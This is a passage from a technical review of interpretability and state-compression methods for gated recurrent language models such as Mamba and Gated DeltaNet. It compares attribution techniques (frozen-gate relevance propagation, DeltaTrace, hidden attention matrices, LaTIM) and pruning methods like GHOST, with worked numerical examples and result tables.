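Frozen gates split a state into contributions that sum to it. With the old state at −2 and u = 2, the gate is 0.881 and the new state is −1.523, of which −1.762 comes from the old state and 0.238 from the input. The common alternative, gradient × input, multiplies each quantity by the new state's true sensitivity to it. This gives −1.762 for the old state and −0.602 for the input, which sum to −2.363 instead of the actual −1.523.

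In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) built an attribution method on this. It passes the model's output score backwards through the layers and tries to preserve the total at each one. To do so, it holds constant the recurrence's input-dependent parameters, the σ(z) factor in SiLU, and half of the product at the output gate. They tested the relevance rankings by removing parts of the input, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. Each run gives a curve of the model's score, and a larger gap between the two curves indicates a better ranking.

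| What the method holds constant | Film reviews (SST-2) | Images (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything listed above | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| All but the SiLU factor | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| All but the output gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| All but the recurrence's parameters | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Freezing the recurrence's parameters therefore mattered most. This doesn't contradict the worked example, where freezing gives the wrong sensitivity. A true sensitivity describes the effect of tiny changes, and removing a word is a large change, so neither the true sensitivity nor the frozen one will necessarily predict its effect.

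Frozen shares can also incorrectly predict the effect of removing an input. In the example with u = 2, the input has a share of +0.238, but replacing it with 0 raises the state from −1.523 to −1, so the input had lowered the state by 0.523.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid freezing altogether. Their method runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with selected tokens masked, and divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Where two factors of a product both change, it splits the joint effect equally between them. For attention, with weights P and values V, the change in output is

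ΔY = P̄ ΔV + ΔP V̄,

where Δ is the difference between the two runs and a bar marks their average. In a Gated DeltaNet layer the method divides the change among values, keys, queries and both gates. It does this in two opposite orders and averages the results. Applied to the change from u = 0 to u = 2 above, an equal split assigns +0.619 to the write and −1.142 to the gate, which add up to the actual −0.523. The total is a fact about the model, but the equal split is a convention.

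Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method, on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion score and on 12 by another. On 48 questions that require combining several facts, its top-ranked sentences included all the supporting facts 96% of the time, compared with 58% for FlashTrace. It also beat FlashTrace on most tasks with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary transformer. The method repairs a weakness of frozen analysis on both architectures, so its success doesn't show that either one is easier to interpret.

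### How gates multiply tokens together

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues treat a gated layer's output as a polynomial in the inputs and use its degree to measure how far the layer is from a linear one. The degree is the largest number of inputs, counting repeats, multiplied together in one term. A fixed recurrence has degree one because its output is a weighted sum of inputs.

For the gated case they simplify Mamba's recurrence to a single channel with a one-number state. The transition, the write vector and the read-out are each proportional to the current input. Leaving out constants, the output after three tokens is

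x₃³ + x₂²x₃² + x₁²x₂x₃².

The last term contains x₁ twice because the layer writes the input times an input-dependent factor. The two later transitions multiply it by x₂ and x₃, and the read-out multiplies it by x₃ again. Its degree is therefore five, or L + 2 for L tokens. (The paper's appendix also gives L + 2, but its main text gives L + 3.) Linear attention has no gates, so its terms are xᵢ²x_L, which have degree three at any length.

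Stacking layers multiplies their degrees, so N layers of linear attention have degree at most 3ᴺ. The number of layers linear attention needs to match one gated layer therefore grows with the logarithm of L. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also prove that four Mamba layers without SiLU functions can express any polynomial of bounded degree, given learned position encodings, padding and enough channels.

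The gap is modest in practice because the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Seven layers of linear attention are enough to match the polynomial degree of one gated layer on 1,000 tokens, and 13 are enough for a million. Large language models have more layers than that, although matching the degree doesn't guarantee that linear attention can express the same polynomial.

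The proof doesn't cover softmax attention. For softmax, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues argue that a polynomial of some degree P can approximate the exponential, which would give an attention layer a degree of 3P + 1 regardless of sequence length. Their argument leaves out the division that makes the weights add up to one. Every token affects the weight of every other through that division, which is the main way softmax attention combines many tokens at once.

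The simplifications also worsen Mamba's performance. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the original Mamba had a perplexity of 25.7 (lower is better). Replacing only the gate functions with polynomials raised it to 26.4, but the full simplified model had 31.1, worse than the transformer's 28.3. The degree calculation relies on a further simplification, in which the gate is proportional to the input.

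The experiments used the original recurrence and real softmax attention, but no convolutions or MLPs. In one task, a model reads a sequence of 20 zeros and ones and must report the length of the current run of ones. A single gated layer with 35 parameters reached about 84% accuracy, and two layers with 63 parameters reached 97%. Four attention layers with 380 parameters reached 56%. On random polynomials of five inputs, the best gated layer had a mean squared error of 9.1, against 19.0 for the best attention layer.

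The counting task suits a gated recurrence unusually well, since the rule

new count = xₜ × (old count + 1)

solves it exactly, with the input itself as the gate. Written as a polynomial, the count after 20 tokens has 20 terms, the longest of which multiplies all 20 inputs. Anyone can understand the rule, while the polynomial is tedious to read. A high degree therefore shows that a layer is far from linear in its inputs, but not that it is hard to explain.

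### Frozen gates and frozen attention patterns

Transformer researchers rely on the same kind of conditional linearity. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) study a language model one prompt at a time. They replace its MLPs with a network that approximates the MLPs' outputs by sums of interpretable features, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their observed values. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, and the researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically describes such graphs, also starts from a locally linear version of the model.

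Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution graphs don't show why attention went to a particular token. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" token, but it doesn't show that attention went to that token because "Aunt" came before it, which is the whole mechanism of induction. For many prompts of this kind, they call their graphs "essentially useless".

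A frozen-gate analysis of a recurrent model would have the same limitation. It could show that a layer wrote "Sally" to the state, kept it and later read it out, but it couldn't explain why the later query matched that key or why the gates in between preserved the entry.

| | Softmax attention | Gated linear recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | the weights pₜᵢ | gates, keys and queries |
| Linear after that | output in the values | output in the values |
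| Left unexplained | why a query matches a key, and how tokens compete for weight | why a query matches a key, and why the gates keep or erase |
| Effect of changing token i on what later tokens receive from the layer | changes its own value and weight, and the weight of every other token | changes its own write, and how much of every earlier write survives |

Since then, researchers have begun to explain the attention patterns that transformer analyses freeze. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it splits exactly into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this on the Aunt Sally prompt and found heads that match features for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed those features from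 those heads' keys, the model stopped answering "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces another method for finding why a head attends to a particular token.

Kamath and colleagues note that their method doesn't directly explain how positions compete for attention. A head may attend to one token because the others scored badly, and the analyst has to look for such cases by hand.

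### Are gates easier to explain than a softmax?

There is a good argument that Mamba-2 is easier to interpret than a transformer. The query-key product in its token-to-token weights still needs an explanation, as it does in a transformer, but the forgetting can be divided among individual tokens. The decay gates multiply, so their logarithms add. If three tokens in a row have gates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, about 40% of an earlier write survives, and the middle token accounts for 77% of the loss on the logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a softmax weight contains a sum over all the tokens that can't be divided this way.

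Gates are also fewer than attention weights, and each is computed at a single position. On 1,000 tokens, one causal softmax head has 500,500 weights, each of which depends on every key up to the query's position, while a Gated DeltaNet head has 1,000 decay gates and 1,000 write gates. Before the fixed curve is applied, a gate is a weighted sum of the entries of xₜ, so the contributions of individual features add up, whereas an attention score depends on pairs of features. Some gates may need little explanation. In a copying test in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), setting the per-head decay of trained models to one left their accuracy unchanged. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that Mamba's average step size rises steadily as its input repeats less often.

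The argument against analyzing these models with their gates frozen is that the gates now do the interesting computation. Input-dependent parameters made Mamba better than S4 at language, so an analysis that freezes them leaves out what distinguishes the two. Reading a gate's value also doesn't explain why the gate took that value. If a gate drops to 0.1 at some word, the analyst still has to find out what in xₜ caused the drop by tracing back through every earlier layer, as with an attention score.

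I find the argument for gates persuasive only for the forgetting itself, and only when each head has a single decay gate. In Gated DeltaNet, the transition also contains the current key, and the order in which these transitions multiply matters, so the loss no longer divides into one number per token. Newer designs also have many more gates. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes separate forget gates for each key channel in Kimi Delta Attention, and Gated DeltaNet-2 adds separate erase and write gates for each channel. With 128 key channels and 128 value channels, each head has 384 gate values at every token, compared with two in Gated DeltaNet. Designers have a reason to accept this, since *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports that the new model averages 53.1% on nine language tasks, one percentage point more than Gated DeltaNet.

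## Measuring states and gates in trained gated models

Gramians and Hankel singular values are defined for a fixed transition, so an analyst studying a gated layer has to pick a text, or average over many texts, before computing anything similar.

### Why there is no single spectrum or Gramian

The eigenvalues of each step's transition don't determine how long a layer retains an input, even in a very small example. Take a Gated DeltaNet state with two rows, with both gates set to one and every key of length one. The transition I − kₜkₜᵀ then has eigenvalues 0 and 1 at every step. If two consecutive tokens have the same key, one of the state's two directions survives both steps, but if their keys are at right angles, nothing from the earlier state survives. Mamba-3's transition also rotates the state by an angle that depends on the token, according to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory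 Dynamics* (2026).

A Gramian does exist for one position in one text. For a Mamba-2 head, the controllability and observability Gramians at token t are

Pₜ = Σᵢ (αₜ ⋯ αᵢ₊₁)² βᵢ² kᵢkᵢᵀ, with i running from 1 to t, and

Qₜ = Σⱼ (αⱼ ⋯ αₜ₊₁)² qⱼqⱼᵀ, with j running from t to the end of the text.

Pₜ depends on every token so far and Qₜ on every token still to come. Both are calculated with the gates fixed at their observed values. A different input would also change the gates, so Pₜ no longer gives the energy needed to drive the state somewhere else. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models* (Gracyk, 2025) derives conditions under which outputs reveal a Mamba layer's state, but only for a fixed step size and fixed matrices, so the conditions don't cover gates.

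Averaging is one way around the problem. When Chahine and colleagues extended their compression method to Mamba, they replaced each channel's changing system with a fixed "mean system", which they then truncated. Other researchers average over the states and queries that a trained model produces on real text, or compute exact values for a single text.

### GHOST: scoring the rows of a Mamba-2 state

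Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, used averages over text to decide which parts of a trained Mamba-2 state to remove. The state of each head has 128 rows, one for each entry of its keys and queries. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the states of all heads take up about 100 megabytes, which the hardware must load and store for every token it generates. GHOST removes rows as follows:

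1. Run the model on 128 passages from WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, and record the state Sₜ and the query qₜ at every token.
2. Measure controllability by the covariance of the state. For the entry in row i and column p, this is Sₜ[i,p]². The idea comes from *emgr* (2016), a framework for estimating Gramians from data: if a row holds large values, inputs evidently reach it.
3. Measure observability by the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of half the squared output with respect to the state. Since the output is Sₜᵀqₜ, the Hessian is qₜqₜᵀ, and its diagonal entry for row i is qₜ[i]².
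4. Multiply the two, sum over tokens, columns and all heads that share the same keys and queries, and take the square root. Up to a constant, the saliency score of row i is √(Σ Sₜ[i,p]² qₜ[i]²).
5. Set the weights that produce the lowest-scoring rows to zero, then rerun the layer so that the scores in the next layer take the change into account.

The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 after each method removed half the rows. Taylor pruning estimates importance from gradients, and magnitude pruning uses only the size of the weights.

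| | 130M | 370M | 780M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 25.85 | 18.13 | 14.97 | 13.17 | 11.46 |
| GHOST | 29.06 | 19.96 | 16.13 | 14.23 | 12.14 |
| Taylor | over 10¹⁵ | 12,647 | 15.13 | 13.94 | 11.50 |
| Random rows | 45.60 | 23.71 | 5,197 | 17.77 | 15.93 |
| Magnitude | 910.0 | 120.3 | 30.57 | 29.34 | 20.04 |

Pruning with GHOST worsens results by between 0.7 and 3.2 points. Taylor pruning does better on the three larger models but destroys the performance of the two smaller ones. Magnitude pruning fails, which means that an analyst can't find the important rows by reading the weights. Across the 6,144 rows of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Menezes and Kyrillidis found no positive correlation between the size of a row's weights and its activity on real text.

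At this level of pruning, most of the useful information comes from the state. Ranking rows by the state term alone gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model a perplexity of 14.56, and ranking by the query term alone gave 16.16, compared with 14.23 for their product. With 90% of the rows removed, however, the state term alone gave a perplexity of 2,158, compared with 25.07 for the product.

### What replaces the error bound

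The truncation bound doesn't carry over to gated layers. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, points out that even for a fixed recurrence, the bound applies to a balanced version of the system rather than one with entries deleted in place. GHOST therefore has no guarantee. It assumes that the calibration text resembles later use, that a row's effect on the current output is a good proxy for its effect on future outputs, that rows can be judged one at a time, and that a small error in one layer stays small in the whole model.

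Menezes and Kyrillidis justify ignoring future outputs on the grounds that the state decays. Summing the score over all tokens limits the error this causes. If a layer stores something and reads it 500 tokens later, the score counts the row's contribution at the later token. But a row that matters only once in 2,000 tokens will still have a low average.

Judging rows one at a time is riskier because their contributions can cancel. If two rows contribute 3 and −2 to an output, removing both gives a squared error of 1, but the squared errors from removing each alone add up to 13.

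Perplexity can also hide the loss of particular abilities. After GHOST removed half the rows of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 73.1% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but from 65.6% to 51.8% on LAMBADA.

### Directions instead of rows

A row is an arbitrary unit if the model spreads one piece of information over many rows. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, therefore kept the full matrices that GHOST reduces to their diagonals. They averaged the products kₜkₜᵀ and qₜqₜᵀ over 4,096 tokens, treated the two averages as Gramians, and applied balanced truncation, which changes the state's coordinates and then deletes some directions. The deletion is an approximation, but the change of coordinates is exact in Mamba-2 because the transition is a single number, and multiplying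 by a number gives the same result in any coordinates.

Halving the state this way raised perplexity by 0.8 points on average over the five Mamba-2 models, compared with 1.6 for GHOST in the same tests. Keeping the same total number of directions but giving some layers more than others reduced the increase to 0.3 points.

In the median head, a single direction holds 87% to 93% of the state's energy and lies close to the average write. Most of the state is thus a kind of running mean of the context, which contains little information about which key goes with which value.

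The exceptions appeared in a retrieval test. Shang and colleagues hid a five-digit number in a 512-token text and asked the models to recall it, which the unpruned models did 76% to 93% of the time. They then reduced one layer at a time to eight directions. In the smallest model, this lowered recall by 67 percentage points for layer 4, 45 for layer 14 and 34 for layer 10, but by at most 5 for any other layer. Recall in the larger models also depended mostly on three layers. Perplexity barely reflects this effect, since two ways of dividing the same total state among the layers differed by 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall.

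This is a causal result about trained models and is more specific than the GHOST scores, but it doesn't depend on linearity. An analyst can average the same products over the keys and queries of a softmax head, and damage a transformer one layer at a time to see which layers a task requires.

### Exact values for one text

Averages are misleading if different texts use different parts of the state. Bhattacharya tested this in Mamba, where each channel has 16 state entries that never mix, so the channel's output is exactly the sum of 16 contributions. One can calculate the squared output error from removing any set of entries by using a table of the products of each pair of contributions, including each with itself, summed over a text. This accounts for cancellations between entries, which scoring entries one at a time misses. On Mamba models, the reconstructed outputs matched the real ones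 to within 2.3 parts in ten million.

Bhattacharya then kept half the entries in each channel, choosing them either once from calibration text or separately for each 1,024-token passage. Choosing them separately roughly halved the error in the most affected layer of each model. This held for Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and two Mamba-2 models.

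To find the cause, Bhattacharya replaced one input-dependent quantity at a time with its average and recomputed the ratio of the two errors. A ratio near one means a fixed choice is as good as one made for each passage.

| Quantity held at its average | Mamba 130M, affected layers | Mamba-2 780M, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Write vector | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read vector | 0.84 | 0.90 |
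| Step size | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The write vector accounts for most of the shift, and the step size accounts for almost none. This makes sense because all 16 entries in a channel share one step size, while the write vector has a separate value for each entry.

The important entries also change within a passage. When they were chosen from the first 512 tokens, the gain on the rest of the passage was only about a fifth to a quarter of the gain from choosing them from that later text. A list of important entries therefore describes one text, or gives a rough average over many. The exact error covers only one layer's output, so its effect on later layers still has to be measured.

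### A score for the influence of each token

In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari rank tokens, whereas the methods so far rank parts of the state. To compute a token's influence score, they carry its write vector through all later transitions, multiply it by the read vector at each later position, and add up the sizes of the results. A token scores highly if its write is strong, the layer retains it, and later positions read it.

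The published algorithm, unlike this formula, leaves out the step size, which Mamba multiplies each write by. A token with a step size of 0.01 therefore gets as much credit for its write vector as a token with a step size of 1, although it writes only a hundredth as much.

Mabrok and Zafari applied the score to one Mamba model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion, one of them trained on SlimPajama, a filtered dataset. In six experiments, they varied the sampling temperature, prompt type, token type, layer, and position of the key information, and introduced small errors such as typos. Scores were higher in the larger models, and 6 to 11 times higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third. Typos raised the score by 6.2% in the smallest model, while errors of various kinds lowered it by 2% to 7% in the SlimPajama model.

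Comparisons of this score between models or layers mean little because its scale is arbitrary. Multiplying a Mamba layer's read vectors and its skip connection by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the score ten times larger. Comparing tokens within one layer avoids this problem, but it favors early tokens, which have more later positions to influence. That may partly explain why prompt tokens scored higher than generated ones.

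The idea that high-scoring tokens matter more is still a hypothesis, because no causal test supports it. Testing it would require deleting high-scoring and low-scoring tokens and comparing how much the output changes, which Mabrok and Zafari didn't do. The typo experiment changed the input but measured only the score again.

### Gate values as a sign of importance

Gates such as Mamba's step size Δₜ can be read without these calculations, and a large step size shows that the layer is replacing old content. For a state entry with a decay rate of 1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old value and multiplies the new write by 0.01, while a step size of 1 keeps 37% and writes at full strength. For an entry with a decay rate of 16, the smaller step size keeps 85% of the old value and the larger keeps almost none of it.

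A gate's value doesn't show whether the new content matters. The write may be close to zero, a later gate may erase it, or later positions may never read it. Step sizes are an especially poor guide to which state entries matter. When Bhattacharya kept half the state entries of the 130-million-parameter Mamba according to step-size activity, perplexity rose from 12.4 to 52.5. Choosing the half by average contribution to the output instead gave a perplexity of 14.2.

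Controlled tasks give some evidence of why gate design matters. Bouhadjar and colleagues trained models with eight layers and up to about 90 million parameters on sequences from artificial grammars. Each visible symbol could stand for several hidden ones, and the model had to use the context to name the right one. One harder version separated the symbols with noise, and another inserted real symbols where the grammar didn't allow them. The table gives the largest models' accuracies in per cent.

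| Model | Plain sequences | Noise | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (no decay gate) | 50 | 41 | 35 |
| Gated linear attention | 75 | 68 | 50 |
| Mamba | 89 | 71 | 63 |
| Mamba-2 | 92 | 67 | 64 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87 | 76 | 57 |
| Transformer | 86 | 77 | 67 |

DeltaNet can't clear its state quickly, and adding a decay gate greatly improved its results on all three tasks. Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute the weaker results of gated linear attention to its separate controls for keeping and writing, which Mamba couples through the step size. That explanation is less secure because the models also differ in state size. In the largest configuration, the state of gated linear attention holds about 52,000 numbers, while Mamba-2's holds 332,000. With noisy gaps of up to 100 items, far longer than those in training, Gated DeltaNet held up best and the transformer fell close to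 chance. None of these experiments measured the values of trained gates, so they support claims about architectures but not about what a given gate value means.

### A gate study that failed its controls

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Mamba to predict five-day stock returns from about 21 years of daily data on 50 large US companies. They then asked whether the model's step sizes, which act as its gates, and its sparse autoencoder features distinguished rising, falling and sideways markets.

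An earlier version of the study reported perfect classification from the features, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 1.00, and described one layer as a crisis detector based on its step sizes. But the model had received some of the variables that defined the market labels, and an extra objective had trained it to predict those labels. After Roy and colleagues removed both, the F1 score fell to 0.398, below the 0.435 of a simple logistic regression on the raw inputs and only slightly above the 0.364 from the same analysis of an untrained Mamba. With labels unrelated to the inputs, the F1 score was 0.343, compared with 0.315 for random features.

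The pattern in the step sizes disappeared too. The average step size was between 0.717 and 0.732 in every layer and type of market, and differed by about 1% between rising and falling markets. Roy and colleagues also tested whether spikes in the step size signalled a change in the type of market. At the best threshold, 2.4% of the spikes did so correctly, against 2.1% expected by chance.

This null result supports only limited conclusions, because the model had no skill at predicting returns on new data. Gates in a model that hasn't learned its task may contain nothing to interpret. The comparison with an untrained network is more widely useful, because any claim that a recurrent model has readable gates or features should pass the same test.

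Roy and colleagues also state that nobody had applied mechanistic interpretability to state space models in any field, and Mabrok and Zafari write that nobody had systematically applied circuit analysis to them. The first statement is wrong and the second is at least exaggerated. Bouhadjar and colleagues cite *Mechanistic evaluation of transformers and state space models* (Aryaman Arora and others, 2025), and Shang and colleagues cite *Mamba Knockout* (2025), in which Endy and others traced factual information through Mamba.

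Those studies address what the important parts contain, which state measurements don't reveal. Bhattacharya found that a simple classifier could use the energies of a layer's state entries to tell English prose, code and technical text apart, with an average accuracy of 99.7%. The model evidently uses its state differently for the three kinds of text, but the energies don't show which words or facts any entry holds.

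## Rewriting the recurrence as an attention matrix

The unrolled sum shows which earlier tokens a layer's output came from. For a token s and a later token t, the weight of s on t is

(read at t) × (transitions at s + 1, …, t) × (write at s).

A token's weight on itself involves no transitions. A hidden attention matrix contains these weights for every pair of tokens, with the gates fixed at their observed values. Multiplying this matrix by the layer's inputs gives the recurrence's outputs exactly, just as multiplying softmax weights by value vectors gives an attention head's output.

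Take a channel whose state is a single number, and let it read three tokens.

| Token | Input | Transition | Write | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The weights and outputs are then as follows.

| | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At token 1 | 1 | | | 2 |
| At token 2 | 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 | | −0.4 |
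| At token 3 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45 | 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 | 1 | 0.9 |

The transition at token 3 scales both older weights in the last row. If that transition were 0.1 instead of 0.5, they would be 0.09 and −0.05.

The weights don't include the size of the inputs. In the last row, token 2 has the smallest weight, but it contributes −0.25 × 4 = −1, which is as large in magnitude as token 3's contribution of 1. Token 1 contributes 0.9, so the two older tokens almost cancel. The state just before token 3 is −0.2, and a reader can't tell from that number that two large contributions went into it.

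Later tokens can only shrink an earlier token's weight in Mamba-2, but in Gated DeltaNet they can also give it a weight it would not otherwise have. Suppose token 1 has the key (1, 0), token 2 has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the query (0, 1), and both write at full strength without decay. Token 2's query is at right angles to token 1's key, so plain linear attention would give token 1 no weight. But in Gated DeltaNet, token 2 first subtracts what the state already returns for its key, which is 0.6 of token 1's value, and its query reads 0.8 of that correction. Token 1's value therefore has a weight of −0.48 in token 2's output, so the entries in the table don't always show which keys matched which queries.

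### Hidden attention in Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived these tables for Mamba to apply explanation methods from transformers. Mamba has far more tables than a transformer does. Each Mamba channel has its own table, which is the sum of smaller tables, one for each entry in the channel's state. A layer of the smallest Vision Mamba, an image classifier, has 384 channels, while a layer of a comparable transformer has three attention heads. The Mamba layer therefore has 128 times as many tables, or 2,048 times as many if we count the smaller tables for the 16 state entries in each channel.

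The tables of one layer are similar because its channels share their read and write vectors and differ only in their decay rates and step sizes. Two later designs, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, avoid most of the problem because they have one table per head.

Ali and colleagues averaged over the channels to get one table for each layer. They combined these tables using attention rollout, a method from transformer research. It adds the identity matrix to each layer's table, to account for the vector that bypasses the layer, and multiplies the results together. The row for the class token, whose final vector goes to the classifier, gives a relevance score for every patch of the image. In a variant that depends on the predicted class, they multiplied each layer's table by an average gradient and kept only the positive entries.

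Averaging across channels can hide real effects. If token 1 has a weight of 0.45 in one channel and −0.45 in another, its average weight is zero, although it changes both channels. Ali and colleagues visually compared tables from a Mamba with 130 million parameters and a transformer with 160 million. The tables looked similar, and in both models the links between distant tokens appeared mainly in deeper layers. But they had applied a softmax to the transformer's scores, while for Mamba they had taken absolute values and rescaled them to a common range. The Mamba processing removes the signs and, as they acknowledge, can make nearly inactive columns look active.

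### Including the rest of the block

The recurrence is only one part of a Mamba block. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the table to the other parts that affect how tokens mix. For a given text and channel, the whole block becomes

output = (output gate) × (hidden attention matrix) × (SiLU factor) × (convolution) × input.

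Each bracket is a matrix. The gate and the SiLU factor are diagonal, because they rescale each position separately, and the convolution matrix contains shifted copies of a short filter. Mamba-2 needs one more diagonal matrix for its normalisation.

The same method works for Griffin, which combines gated linear recurrences with local attention, and for RWKV. In Griffin, the short convolution comes before the recurrence and the output gate after it, as in Mamba. Wolf and colleagues used a version of RWKV older than RWKV-7. It divides by a sum of exponentials, so its weights are positive and add up to one before the output gate, as in softmax attention. Their formula for RWKV leaves out a step that mixes neighbouring tokens in the values.

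The researchers ran the same tests on both groups of maps, using ImageNet photographs. In the deletion tests, they blacked out between 10% and 90% of each image in order of relevance and recorded the classifier's average accuracy. In the segmentation test, they measured how well the highlighted area overlapped with the object's outline. All figures are percentages.

| Method and map | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with object |
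|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights: Mamba, recurrence only | 17.3 | 34.0 | 45.1 |
| Raw weights: Mamba, whole block | 13.3 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Raw weights: transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 36.9 |
| Rollout: Mamba, recurrence only | 18.8 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| Rollout: Mamba, whole block | 12.8 | 50.0 | 58.5 |
| Rollout: transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| With gradients: Mamba, recurrence only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
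| With gradients: Mamba, whole block | 11.4 | 51.3 | 62.5 |
| With gradients: transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 60.6 |

The whole-block maps are clearly better than the recurrence-only maps of the same Mamba model. Comparing Mamba with the transformer is much harder. Ali and colleagues warn that such tests compare explanations of one model and don't show that one model is more explainable than another. They also suspect that blacking out patches hurts Mamba more, since its accuracy was often lower regardless of which patches were blacked out first. The same warning applies to the whole-block maps, even though they lead on every measure.

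Most of the improvement came from parts other than the recurrence. With gradients, a separate test of the components gave an overlap of 53.2% for the recurrence alone and 62.5% for the whole block. Removing the convolution reduced the overlap to 50.6%, and removing the output gate reduced it to 55.8%. Removing the SiLU factor made almost no difference.

A map's overlap with the object is a poor test of its faithfulness. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found an ImageNet photograph in which a Chinese watermark influenced Vision Mamba's prediction. The watermark was not part of the object, so a faithful map would highlight it and get a lower overlap score.

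On language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the whole-block maps raised one perturbation score by about 0.02, from roughly 0.92. Wolf and colleagues also used maps from a smaller Mamba to add explanations to prompts. On Snarks, a sarcasm-recognition test, this raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.5% to 53.1% with recurrence-only maps and to 56.2% with whole-block maps. The explanations helped the larger model answer correctly, but they may not describe how it decides, because they came from a different model.

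### Relevance propagation

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues object that hidden attention has the same weaknesses as ordinary attention when used as an explanation, since a token with a high weight may not have mattered. Their method, MambaLRP, passes the output score backwards through the model instead of building an attention matrix. It divides the score into shares whose total must stay the same at every layer, a requirement called conservation.

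Gradient × input meets this requirement in a linear function. If y = 2a + 3b, the shares are 2a and 3b, which add up to y. But Mamba's output gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If they are 3 and 2, their product is 6, and gradient × input assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which halves each share to 3, so the shares add up to 6.

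For each step of the recurrence, gradient × input gives

relevance of what goes in = relevance of what comes out + relevance that passes through the gates.

The last term breaks conservation, and MambaLRP removes it by freezing the gates. This guarantees that the shares add up, apart from small losses at bias terms, but not that each share is right.

The faithfulness tests measured the gap between the two removal curves described earlier, where a larger gap is better. These results are for a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters on text and a small Vision Mamba on images.

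| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Sentence pairs | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.04 | −1.43 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Hidden attention, rollout | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.29 | 2.43 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.34 | 2.68 |
| Relevance propagation without the Mamba rules | 0.82 | 5.31 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 0.90 | 4.72 |

MambaLRP won every comparison, but the hidden-attention methods in this table used recurrence-only maps, so the results don't show how MambaLRP compares with the whole-block version.

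Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths and three context lengths. When an instruction-tuned Mamba retrieved the passkey, the most relevant tokens were where the passkey was. They note that in harder cases a model can produce the right token while relying on unrelated text, which measuring accuracy alone would not reveal.

### LaTIM

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, return to token-to-token tables but keep a whole vector for each pair of tokens until the end. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers and a width of 1,024, far too many channels for anyone to inspect table by table. LaTIM follows token j through the block to the output at position i:

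1. Split the convolution's output into the parts that come from each of the last few tokens.
2. Apply SiLU to each part separately.
3. Multiply each part by the hidden attention weights of its channel, and add the skip connection.
4. Multiply by the output gate at position i and apply the block's output matrix.

The result is a vector Tᵢ(xⱼ), the contribution of token j to position i. For Mamba-2, the method also fixes the normalisation divisor at its observed value.

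The second step is an approximation, because SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the convolution, the true value is SiLU(2) = 1.762, but adding the separate SiLUs gives 2 × SiLU(1) = 1.462. Wolf and colleagues instead hold the factor σ(2) = 0.881 constant, which gives each token 0.881 and the correct total. LaTIM's error therefore comes from how it splits SiLU, and other methods of explaining Mamba can avoid it.

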